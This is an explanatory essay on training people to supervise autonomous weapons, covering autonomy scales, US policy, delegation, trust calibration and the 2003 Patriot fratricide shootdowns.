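# Training human supervisors for highly autonomous systems, including ethical decisions on the battlefield

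## From operating a weapon to supervising one

People who supervise an autonomous system set its tasks and limits, watch what it does and can step in, but do not carry out the task themselves. Pilots do this when the autopilot flies the aircraft. Military crews who once found a target, aimed and fired now oversee computers that do part of this work, and in a few systems all of it. The person in charge is still responsible for the result. Supervisors need different training from operators because their job is to watch the machine and judge when it is wrong.

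Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which one or more people keep programming a computer and receiving information from it while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and effectors. In an air-defence battery, for instance, a supervisor might decide which area to protect and whether the system may fire without human approval, and leave the tracking and the launch to the machine.

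After Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, Hawley and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory described a problem with using people to supervise automation. Designers automate a task because they think the system will do it better than people, then keep a person on hand to overrule it when it is wrong. They assume, without saying so, that this person can tell when that is. Hawley and colleagues used the term "positive human control" for a firing decision that deserves to count as human, meaning that the supervisor has thought the problem through rather than just accepted the system's recommendation. Accepting it without checking is automation bias. An observer may be unable to tell the two apart, since the supervisor presses the same button either way.

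### Levels of autonomy

A supervisor's share of the job depends on how much of it the machine does. The usual measure is a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated in 2000. Kiernan, in *Human Factors Considerations in Autonomous Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems*, calls it the most accepted scale of machine autonomy. The levels are paraphrased below.

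1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out that recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
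10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Suppose a radar detects an unknown object flying fast towards an air base. At level 1, the operator reads the radar picture, uses the object's height, speed and radio replies to work out whether it is a missile, a drone or a friendly aircraft, then chooses a launcher and fires. At level 5, the computer identifies the object as a hostile missile and proposes an interceptor, but it cannot fire until the supervisor approves. At level 10, the computer identifies the object, chooses an interceptor and fires without giving the people in the command post a say or having to inform them.

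The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal in practice because a supervisor's inaction, which prevents the shot at level 5, permits it at level 6. A supervisor who is tired, confused or busy with another track will therefore make opposite mistakes at the two levels, even with the same machine and the same screen.

A single number also cannot show that a system is highly automatic in gathering and sorting information but leaves the choice of target to a person. For this reason, Kiernan reports, Parasuraman and Wickens later proposed setting the level separately for each stage of the work. They advised against autonomy in decisions that bear on lethality or human safety until designers could assure its reliability. (Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that the machine only needs to be better than a human in the same position, not perfect.) Kiernan also describes a newer model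 with three axes: how complex a mission the machine can handle, how difficult an environment, and how independently of people. By that measure, two weapons that need exactly the same human input can differ widely in autonomy. Their supervisors' jobs would differ too, though the ten-point scale would not show the difference.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate uses a coarser vocabulary, built on the "loop" of steps from finding a target to striking it. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief gives the common definitions. With a human in the loop, the system applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system selects and applies force by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes. On the ten-point scale, level 5 puts the human in the loop, level 6 on it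 and level 10 out of it. Levels 8 and 9 do not fit these categories well, because a person who is not told about an engagement is poorly placed to override it.

Whether a person operates a weapon or supervises it depends on orders as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator made the final decision on whether to engage. A commander could change that setting without changing the aircraft, which would immediately change the supervisor's job.

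Having a person in the loop does not guarantee much control either. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone overseeing several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and act on it before harm occurs. This is testimony rather than measurement, but it rightly focuses on whether the person has the time, information and ability to disagree.

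### What the law asks of a supervisor

Three duties under the law of armed conflict bear directly on a supervisor's decisions. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, so a supervisor who sees that the system has classed an ambulance as an armoured vehicle must stop the attack. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. For example, bringing down a small reconnaissance drone over a crowded market may gain too little to justify the harm from falling wreckage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians, and calling off an attack when the facts change, such as when a bus pulls up beside the target.

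Kiernan names only distinction (as "discrimination") and proportionality, and explains proportionality as using a level of force that suits the threat. This explanation leaves out the civilians the rule exists to protect, and would make the supervisor's task look easier than it is. A computer can match a weapon to a threat from a table, but weighing likely civilian deaths against a military gain requires knowing what the gain is worth to the operation, which the weapon's sensors can't measure. Kiernan cites critics who go further and argue that no definition of "civilian" or "disproportionate suffering" could be airtight in combat.

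The level of autonomy determines when a supervisor can carry out these duties. At level 5, the supervisor can do so before each shot. At level 10, the only chance comes before activation, when someone decides where the system may operate, for how long and against what. The judgement about the bus then has to be a guess about whether buses use that road. This is delegation in the strict sense, which means assigning a task with limits on how, where and when the machine may do it. At high levels of autonomy, most of the legal work is setting those limits.

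A supervisor can know the three duties without being able to apply them. Hawley and colleagues separate knowledge, skill and competency. Knowledge is background information, or "knowing about" something, such as being able to state the rule on proportionality. A written examination tests little beyond this. Skill is "knowing how to do" a task to a given level of proficiency, such as finding the civilian building on the display and halting an engagement before the missile leaves. A competency is a set of skills performed to a specific standard under specific conditions, and it refers to the whole job. A competent supervisor can work through a night of mixed real and false alarms, with a failing radio link, and still make lawful decisions at the required standard.

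### What US policy requires

The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It divides weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of these, designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security matches the semi-autonomous class roughly to a human in the loop and the operator-supervised class to a human on the loop.

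Designers must build all of these weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but that it may operate autonomously once someone has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy it. A person therefore does not have to approve each shot, although many readers think the phrase requires this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels". According to Just Security, US diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement changes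 with the setting.

The directive is somewhat more specific about training. The military services must certify that operators are trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures so that they can exercise that judgement and follow the law of war. They must also set up and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, three senior officials must verify that its interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgement.

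In Hawley and colleagues' terms, the directive firmly supports knowledge and aims at competency without defining it. It sets no passing standard for supervisors and no minimum exposure to machine errors. It requires periodic review of the training but sets no fixed interval for re-examining the people who have taken it.

The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons from the senior officials' review. These weapons defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, and they target objects such as missiles and drones rather than people. The services must still certify the operators. But supervisors of these weapons have the least time to think, and the exemption removes the only outside check on whether their training works. There is a sensible reason for the exemption, since such weapons mostly shoot at incoming munitions, but that reason holds only if the system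 does not mistake a friendly aircraft for a munition.

It is unclear whether the 2023 directive is still in force. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force two weeks after that deadline, and no new version had been publicly reported by early December. This is weak evidence that the 2023 text still stands, because the Pentagon could have updated it without an announcement. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV.

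The doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. Asked about it, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present, but anyone planning a training course has to prepare for the future systems. The presidential memorandum also ordered a national-security AI curriculum within 120 days. As described, the curriculum offers mostly knowledge, teaching staff to use AI systems according to guidance and to keep up with what the systems can and cannot do.

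### Supervised weapons in use

Supervised autonomy has had its largest combat trial in Ukraine. The Cipher Brief describes two systems that give people different roles. The Octopus interceptor drone finds and destroys incoming Russian drones without a human approving each intercept, because in a mass attack waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Avengers, a targeting platform that does not fire weapons, analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then validate. At that rate, they would have to validate more than one a minute, around the clock, and The Cipher Brief asks at what point such validation becomes a fiction. Full autonomy remains rare, and most systems use autonomy to steer through jamming or to home in on a target at the end of a flight. One reported exception is the Russian V2U. Just Security cites Ukrainian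 intelligence on this munition, which was deployed in February 2025 and can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

Avengers also exposes a gap in the American rules. Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so its training clauses might not cover an analyst who validates targets for a comparable American program. CSIS proposes closing the gap by treating the targeting software itself as a weapon system.

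The number of American supervisors is likely to grow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The memo also set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services on career fields for robotics. Decisions about who will do this work are therefore coming before there is much agreement on what it requires.

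Three questions need answers before anyone can train supervisors well. Does overseeing a machine that does nearly everything require a different kind of training, or only more of the training that operators already get? How can people learn to make a decision, and stay good at it, when the job almost never requires them to make it? Kiernan raises this problem most sharply for ethical decisions in battle, which a supervisor may never be meant to make for real. And what would a test have to measure to distinguish a supervisor who catches the machine's mistakes from one who has not yet encountered any?

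## Whether the highest levels of autonomy need new kinds of training

The idea that highly autonomous machines need differently trained supervisors dates back at least to a 2007 NATO study of uninhabited military vehicles. In its chapter on how people and automation work together, Galster and eight co-authors suggested that the highest levels of autonomy may require types of operator training that lower levels do not. Kiernan applied this suggestion to armed drones. According to Kiernan, Galster and colleagues thought that supervising people already provided a model for the necessary skills. A drone's supervisor would delegate and communicate much as the leader of a human team does. Kiernan cites no experiment in support of this, so it is best read as a hypothesis.

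The same NATO study also contains nearly the opposite idea. In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, an early release of the study's introduction and conclusions, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) wrote that highly "intelligent" vehicles might need operators with only general skills and knowledge. Armed forces could then recruit from a larger pool. Both ideas can be right if they concern different parts of the job. The supervisor of a drone that flies itself doesn't need to learn to fly it, but someone still has to judge what it does with its weapons. An armed force that considered only the reduced need for flight training might shorten the course and leave out training in that judgment, which has become harder.

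### The argument step by step

Kiernan gives the conclusion without much of the reasoning. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. At low levels of autonomy, practising the task also trains a person to oversee it.
2. At the highest level, the supervisor no longer does the task, but sets limits beforehand and decides when to stop the machine.
3. Practising the task does not teach people to set limits or to decide when to stop.
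4. So supervisors at the highest level need training that operators at lower levels do not.

Practising a task teaches people something about overseeing a machine that does it. A gunner who has picked out hundreds of tanks through a thermal sight will often notice when a computer has labelled a tractor as a tank. But this practice doesn't teach the gunner how the computer classifies vehicles or in what conditions it tends to fail. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the US Navy's training-systems centre, cites 1990s research on a similar problem with cockpit automation. Pilots had incomplete or wrong ideas of what the automation could do, and had trouble applying in the aircraft what they had learned in the classroom. These pilots knew how to fly, and their autopilots were far below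 level 10 on Sheridan's scale. Supervisors therefore need training about the machine, as well as the task, well before autonomy reaches the highest level.

The claim about what supervisors do at the highest level combines two jobs that belong to different levels. Supervisors can decide when to stop the machine at level 6, where they have a veto, but at level 10 they can only set limits beforehand. The NATO group did not expect weapons to reach level 10. Draper and colleagues concluded that a human would still make the final decision to engage a target, and that supervisors would have to judge a vehicle's other decisions quickly and override the bad ones. When Galster and colleagues wrote about the highest levels, they probably had in mind a vehicle that plans and flies by itself while a person decides when to fire. Applying their claim to weapons that select their own targets extends it well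 beyond that case.

Most of the argument depends on whether practising the task teaches people to set limits. Practice does teach some of what they need. Someone who has never hunted mobile missile launchers won't know how far one can drive in the twenty minutes after it fires, so can't choose a sensible search area. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, includes operational experience among the things that commanders of autonomous systems need. But a skilled pilot deals with each situation as it comes, and seldom has to write down in advance everything that would change the decision. Doing so looks like a separate skill, although the evidence is thin. Devitt cites a 2021 study by Rydmark and colleagues, which found that training people to handle uncertain information without time pressure can help them decide faster when time is short. People can apparently learn one part of this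 judgement away from the task, but that doesn't show that experienced operators lack it. A direct test would give the same autonomous system to experienced operators and to people trained in delegation, then compare the limits each group set. Neither Kiernan nor Devitt reports such a test.

A single level also cannot describe a machine that is more autonomous in some functions than in others. Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues add in *There's no "I" in HAT* (HAT stands for human-agent teaming) that the level can change during a mission. A drone could be at level 10 for avoiding mountains, level 7 for choosing a route and level 5 for firing, so it would be hard to decide who should attend a course for "level 10 supervisors".

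Rebensky and colleagues recommend starting from the tasks instead. Their method, adapted from research on human teams, has seven steps. The analyst describes every task in the mission, separates those for people from those for machines, and lists the help that each must give the other. The analyst then describes how the tasks depend on one another and how control passes between people and machines. The last three steps are to identify the critical tasks, identify the skills they demand, and connect those skills to the team's goals so that trainers know what to teach. This method would reveal a training need wherever a person's decision changes, regardless of the machine's level on the autonomy scale.

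### Supervising machines as if they were people

If supervising a machine resembles supervising people, officers already have much of the training. Draper and colleagues argue that delegating to intelligent subordinates has worked throughout the history of warfare, so people should direct machines by this method, which they already know and trust.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, adds that armed forces have long let machines kill without direct supervision, most plainly with landmines. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons, because people design them, give them missions, and choose when and where to use them. On this view, approving an autonomous weapon resembles approving the release of any other destructive munition, and a lawful planning process by a trained and certified staff supplies the human judgement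 that policy demands. The comparison with mines is limited, because a mine stays where it is and reacts to whatever sets it off, so a planner can predict its effects from a map far better than those of a weapon that searches for targets. Deveraux still wants special training and certification for everyone who plans or orders the use of these weapons. Soldiers who qualified would get a skill identifier code on their personnel record, and their units would work through an employment checklist before each use.

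It also matters who has learned to delegate. Officers and sergeants practise it for years, but a junior specialist at a drone console may have had very little practice and could still have to decide what the drone may do next.

A more serious objection is that machines, unlike human subordinates, cannot be relied on to infer what an order leaves unsaid. Hurley (2026), an F-15 instructor pilot, describes in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* how commanders state their intent, planners turn it into rules and instructions, and aircrews carry them out. In Hurley's account, this works because aircrews interpret the intent, perform tasks that the orders only imply, and adjust when things change. A flight lead who sends a wingman against a group of enemy aircraft can then concentrate on something else. A human wingman ordered to guard a tanker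 aircraft will not leave it alone to chase a fleeing fighter for 200 kilometres, even if nobody has said not to, but a drone might unless its instructions forbid it.

Hurley therefore wants planners to keep some authority they might otherwise delegate. Planners would decide on actions with effects beyond the immediate fight, such as changing the time of a strike or switching on a radar that reveals the force's position. Aircrews would keep the purely tactical decisions. For example, a drone could supply sensor data to help identify an aircraft, while a person decided whether the aircraft was hostile and whether to fire.

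Devitt similarly argues that good orders to people leave room for interpretation, while orders to machines have to list many more options and specify which risks are acceptable in each. An experienced officer's best habits, such as giving brief orders and leaving the details to a trusted subordinate, could therefore do harm. Delegation is the central skill, as the analogy with supervising people suggests, but basing training on that analogy is risky because it may encourage supervisors to delegate in the wrong way.

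Rebensky and colleagues report that people tend to assume a machine teammate will and should act like a human, so they mispredict what it will do. They propose borrowing perspective taking, an exercise from cross-cultural training in which learners try to see a situation as the other party does. With a drone, this would mean working out what its sensors can detect from its position and what its software classifies as a target. They also discuss giving machines human features to encourage perspective taking. For weapons this seems unwise, since it could strengthen the assumption that causes the mispredictions.

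Hurley goes too far in claiming that language models, unlike people, cannot resolve ambiguity from context or by asking for clarification. Current models often do both. The software in a weapon may be much simpler, however, and guessing the intent correctly most of the time is not good enough for a missile. Better software would also change the training problem. Supervisors soon learn to spell everything out for a machine that takes every order literally. If the machine correctly infers what they leave unstated 99 times in a row, they may stop spelling it out, even though the machine could misinterpret the next order.

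Hurley also rejects the common phrase "human-machine teaming", which implies that the person and the machine share responsibility. Following the ethicist Heather Roff, Hurley prefers "augmentation", in which the machine extends what one person can attend to and that person alone remains responsible. Rebensky and colleagues, by contrast, expect machines to keep shifting "from tool to teammate".

The choice between "team" and "augmentation" would affect how instructors review an exercise. If a drone destroyed the wrong truck, instructors who think in terms of a team might ask what the drone and its supervisor each did wrong. With augmentation, the trainee would have to explain why they gave the drone that task with those limits. Hurley's approach is better for training supervisors because nobody can hold a drone to account. Research on teams is still useful. Rebensky and colleagues cite findings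 that people who monitor a colleague too closely neglect their own work, while people who monitor too little may let the team's performance suffer. A supervisor has to strike the same balance when monitoring a machine.

### Delegation, crew coordination and trust

The NATO study describes a method of delegation called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. According to Draper and colleagues, the operator hands tasks to the computer through a set of contracts that limit what it may do, but keeps the authority to overrule it. In training, a trainee might receive a commander's intent, such as keeping enemy drones away from a bridge until dusk, and turn it into a task, an area, a time limit, and a list of situations in which the machine must get approval before acting. Hurley adds that orders to machines must contain no contradictions and no missing preconditions. The instructor would then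 run the orders exactly as written, so if the trainee forgot to exclude friendly drones, the simulated system would shoot them down. This teaches more than a written test, because people reading their own orders tend to fill in what they meant to say.

**Crew resource management** training teaches aircrews to use all the people and information available to them. Crew members learn to speak up when something looks wrong, check each other's work and share out tasks when one person has too much to do. Kiernan notes that airlines and air forces have taught it for decades, and suggests tailoring it to crews that include machines. Anania and colleagues expect parts of it to carry over, especially those on communication, but also want to add tools that show people what the automation is doing and why. Unlike a captain, who can hear doubt in a co-pilot's voice and ask about it, a drone's supervisor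 gets only the information that the designers chose to display.

Crew resource management may help most with how the people around the machine work together. Draper and colleagues call the transfer of control between operators or control stations one of the most complex and risky phases of a drone's operation. They recommend initial and recurrent training in it, with checklists, and say that the person taking over should know at least as much about the situation as the person handing over. An exercise could change crews mid-mission and require the new supervisor, before taking control, to state where the drone is, what it may do without approval, and which of its limits it is about to reach.

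Anania and colleagues want operators to learn when to hand tasks to the automation and when to take them back, because people lose track of the situation when they have too much or too little to do. Trainers could let them practise this by changing who does what during an exercise, for instance by returning navigation to the trainee just as a target appears.

**Calibrating trust.** A supervisor with calibrated trust relies on a machine as much as its performance warrants. Too much trust leads to automation bias, and too little leads the supervisor to ignore good advice or do work the machine could have done. Anania and colleagues cite research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that automation less than about 70 per cent reliable can make people perform worse than they would without it. Anania and colleagues recommend teaching operators how the system works, letting them use it, and giving them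 refresher training on its reliability and limitations.

Trainees would need more than one reliability figure, because a drone that identifies vehicles well in a sunlit desert may do badly in a foggy town. They would need to predict in each case whether they should rely on the machine, and then see the result. They would also need to understand the machine's own figures. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that is 95 per cent confident it has found an enemy truck, when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool its sensor. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model of a truck, so the supervisor can't use it to judge whether the enemy is trying to deceive the robot. Hurley wants systems to report where the sensor was, when it made the observation and how uncertain the result is, which would at least give a trainee something to check.

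Trust calibration is also the strongest reason to train with real aircraft. US Air Force officials said in 2024 that training with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to accompany piloted fighters, would be virtual, so that the jets would fly less and cost less to maintain. Hurley objects that simulators are necessary but not sufficient, because live flight brings variable conditions, friction and behaviour that a simulator cannot fully reproduce. Hurley offers no measurements, but the objection is reasonable. A simulated drone fails only in the ways its programmers thought of, so trainees could learn how far to trust the simulator but misjudge the real aircraft. Simulation is still the only acceptable way to practise some things, such as what happens when a supervisor lets a mistaken attack go ahead.

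### Two lists of skills

Rebensky et al. and Anania et al. have each tried to list what people need to work with autonomous machines. Both groups mainly reviewed earlier research rather than measuring supervisors at work, and Rebensky et al. took many of their entries from studies of human teams. The Rebensky list therefore rests partly on the assumption that working with machines resembles working with people, so it cannot count as independent evidence of that resemblance.

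Rebensky and colleagues say that everyone needs to know, among other things, what the machine can do and what each team member's role is. They argue that as the machine takes on more tasks and riskier ones, people need more adaptability, calibrated trust, perspective taking and skill in managing a team, and should take part in developing the machine. As the team or its work becomes more complex, for example because one person is responsible for several drones in different places, they say people need to monitor performance well, be open to new experience and overcome their biases about machines.

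This partly supports Galster and colleagues, since the demands on the supervisor grow with the machine's responsibility. But those demands grow gradually, with no point where an entirely different kind of training begins. Some entries, such as openness to experience, are also personality traits, which an armed force could select for more easily than it could teach.

Anania and colleagues group their nine entries under communication, trust and workload: applying rules, knowing how the system functions, coordinating a team, assessing the situation, making deliberate decisions, troubleshooting, recognising unusual patterns, trusting automation appropriately, and being willing to work as a team. Most of these would be familiar to any aircrew instructor. Anania and colleagues expect some new skills, and they expect the function of existing ones to change. Troubleshooting, for instance, has meant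 finding out why part of an aircraft has failed, but with an autonomous drone it could mean finding out why the drone turned back when nothing was broken.

Both lists include knowledge of what the machine can do and trust that matches it, and both papers treat monitoring as essential. Neither list has an entry for setting a weapon's limits before launch. The closest entries are "deliberate decision making" in Anania and colleagues, which covers decisions thought out in advance, and "team management" in Rebensky and colleagues, which includes setting goals and planning work. Neither list names legal or ethical judgement as a skill, although Rebensky and colleagues mention the moral problems of remote weapons. A course built only from these lists would prepare people to work alongside a drone, but not to decide before launch what it may attack once nobody can contact it.

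### Writing the instructions before launch

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, addresses this gap with the advance control directive. The idea comes from medicine, where an advance care directive records which treatments a patient would want or refuse if they became unable to decide. An advance control directive would set out what an autonomous system may and may not do while people can't intervene. Devitt has in mind systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as software that counters a cyberattack, systems that act so slowly that people's attention fades, such as an undersea vehicle on a long patrol, and systems that operate in such numbers that nobody could watch them all.

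A directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, and the missions it may perform. It would set out the legal obligations, the commander's goals and the risks the commander will accept. It would also specify who is responsible for each function, what happens to a damaged vehicle, and what records the system must keep. A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people who know the operation.

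Training for this would take place largely in simulation. Devitt proposes slowing down a cyber defence system until the trainee can examine each decision, and speeding up an undersea patrol so that its few important events come close together. The trainee would judge each action, change the directive and run the mission again. The skills Devitt lists include reasoning about complex hypothetical situations, knowing the machine's capabilities and halting conditions, communicating with it, following chains of cause and effect, and reasoning with probabilities.

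Hypothetical reasoning includes considering cases in which the machine does nothing. Devitt asks what a naval drone should do if it passes a stranded vessel with civilians aboard and helping them might reveal its position. If someone has only specified when the drone may attack, it will sail past without helping.

A simple calculation shows why probabilities matter. Suppose that a drone is looking for missile launchers mounted on trucks. It correctly flags 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other trucks. On a busy public road, 100 of every 10,000 trucks are launchers. For every 10,000 trucks, the drone will flag 95 launchers and 198 harmless trucks, so only about a third of its targets will be real. Suppose instead that the directive confines it to a military road where half the trucks are launchers. Of 10,000 trucks, it will flag 4,750 launchers and 100 others, so about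 98 per cent of its targets will be real. The drone is equally accurate in both cases, and the difference comes from a person's choice of road. Someone who had learned only that the drone was "95 per cent accurate" might have chosen the wrong one.

Devitt also reports a wealth of evidence from medicine that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that a machine will not revise what was agreed. The restriction helps, but the machine's inability to revise its instructions may be a drawback, because a drone out of contact, unlike a doctor, can't tell that a directive doesn't fit the situation unless its instructions describe what a bad fit looks like. The most important instruction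 may therefore be what the drone should do when nothing in the directive matches, and trainees should practise writing it.

Devitt's example of the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War gives similar grounds for caution, because a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led the British forces to disaster. Trainees would need to learn to recognise when a situation is too changeable for any directive, and to refuse to launch in such cases.

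The work might also suit a different sort of person. Devitt thinks commanders of autonomous systems need patience with detail, openness to other people's expertise and the stamina for many hours of simulation, while courage under fire matters less. Training would also differ by rank. The commander who signs a directive must know the system in detail, but senior leaders need only a good summary of its main decision points and limits.

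### One mission at three levels

Comparing one mission across levels of autonomy can show how much of this training is new. In this mission, an uncrewed aircraft searches a 60-kilometre stretch of road for a truck-mounted missile launcher and tries to destroy it. The aircraft, road and target stay the same, and the table shows what the supervisor must decide at each level and how a trainee could practise those decisions.

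| Level | What the aircraft does | What the supervisor decides | Matching exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proposes an attack and waits for approval | Is this truck a launcher? Are civilians too close? If the sensor lost the truck for a minute, is this the same one? | The trainee works through a series of proposed attacks, some of them mistaken, and states the evidence before approving or refusing each one. |
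| 6 | Attacks after 30 seconds unless the supervisor vetoes | Before flight: is 30 seconds long enough, and on which parts of the road? In flight: which aircraft needs attention, should this attack go ahead, and is it time to withdraw permission altogether? | The trainee supervises four aircraft in real time while answering the radio. The instructor mixes sound attacks with some that the trainee should stop. |
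| 10 | Searches and attacks without contact | Should it launch at all? Which road, at what hours, against what description of a launcher? How many attacks may it make, and what ends the mission? | The trainee writes a directive. The instructor runs it through hundreds of simulated missions, including events it does not mention. The trainee revises it, then signs it or refuses to launch. |

At all three levels, the supervisor needs to know what a launcher looks like and how much harm to civilians the attack could justify. Practice at level 5 teaches much of this and would help at the other two. At level 6, the supervisor also has to divide attention between aircraft and remember that each will attack unless the supervisor objects. Approving single attacks does not teach this. At level 10, the supervisor can exercise judgement only through the directive and the decision to launch.

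Galster and colleagues were therefore probably right that high autonomy calls for additional training, but the need begins below the top of the scale, once the machine can act unless someone stops it. The need changes when nobody can stop it. Writing and testing limits for the machine is the best candidate for a new kind of training. Military planning has precedents for this, but planners have mostly written for people who could interpret what they meant.

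A single flight could also pass through all three levels. The aircraft might request approval while the radio link is good, switch to a veto period as jamming slows the messages, and continue alone when the link fails. A supervisor trained separately at each level might not notice when silence began to permit attacks. Exercises should include these changes, preferably without warning. They should also include the planners, because if the link fails, the last person to have exercised judgement over the attack may be a staff officer who wrote the limits the day before and has never sat at the console.

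## What supervisors must be able to do: the Patriot missile crews

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. The US Army has used it since the 1980s, and it can fire unless somebody stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Army Research Laboratory spent years studying what the Patriot crews had lacked, and its reports describe in unusual detail what a weapon's supervisors must be able to do.

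### The two shootdowns

A Patriot battery's three-person firing crew consists of a tactical control officer, an assistant, and a communications operator. The tactical control officer usually decides whether to fire. At battalion level, a tactical director coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the computer cannot fire until an operator authorises it (level 5 on Sheridan's scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6). Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

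The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) argues that the mode suited Patriot badly because Patriot works in the more crowded air lower down, where the computer is more likely to misidentify something. At first the Army told crews not to use the mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that crews engaged them in fully automatic mode in both Gulf wars. Hawley believes success in 1991 made the Army complacent.

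In 2003 a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew had reason to think the aircraft was a missile heading for them. They had to rely on a symbol on a screen, the computer's classification, and whatever they could learn by searching the system's data or asking other units. The rules let them fire at such a missile in self-defence, and the battery shot the Tornado down.

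Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a second look. The US Navy F/A-18 was shot down under this arrangement:

1. Electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the computer reported as a ballistic missile. There was no missile.
2. The tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for a possible shot.
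3. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired without any further order.
4. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile, but it did find the F/A-18.

The director gave an order that would have been harmless at level 5, but the batteries were at level 6. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

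Crews had to decide quickly, although Hawley gives no timings for either shootdown. A ballistic missile falling at 1.5 kilometres per second covers 90 kilometres in a minute. Major General Michael Vane, who asked the laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

An Army board of inquiry found there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor before it hit the F/A-18, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The board may be right that the evidence existed, but a person still had to find and understand it while the interceptor was in the air. If the Army couldn't expect its crews to do that, it shouldn't have counted the abort button as human control.

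US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. A crew that always trusted the computer would have been right nine times, which helps explain why that habit is so hard to break.

### What the investigators blamed

The board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement, and considered the weapon too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, identify that standard as Table VIII of the 12 "gunnery tables" that Patriot crews work through. A crew that passes it counts as qualified for operations. Experts interviewed by the laboratory said that this certificate was really a learner's permit, showing that a crew could handle a battle in which everything was what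 it appeared to be.

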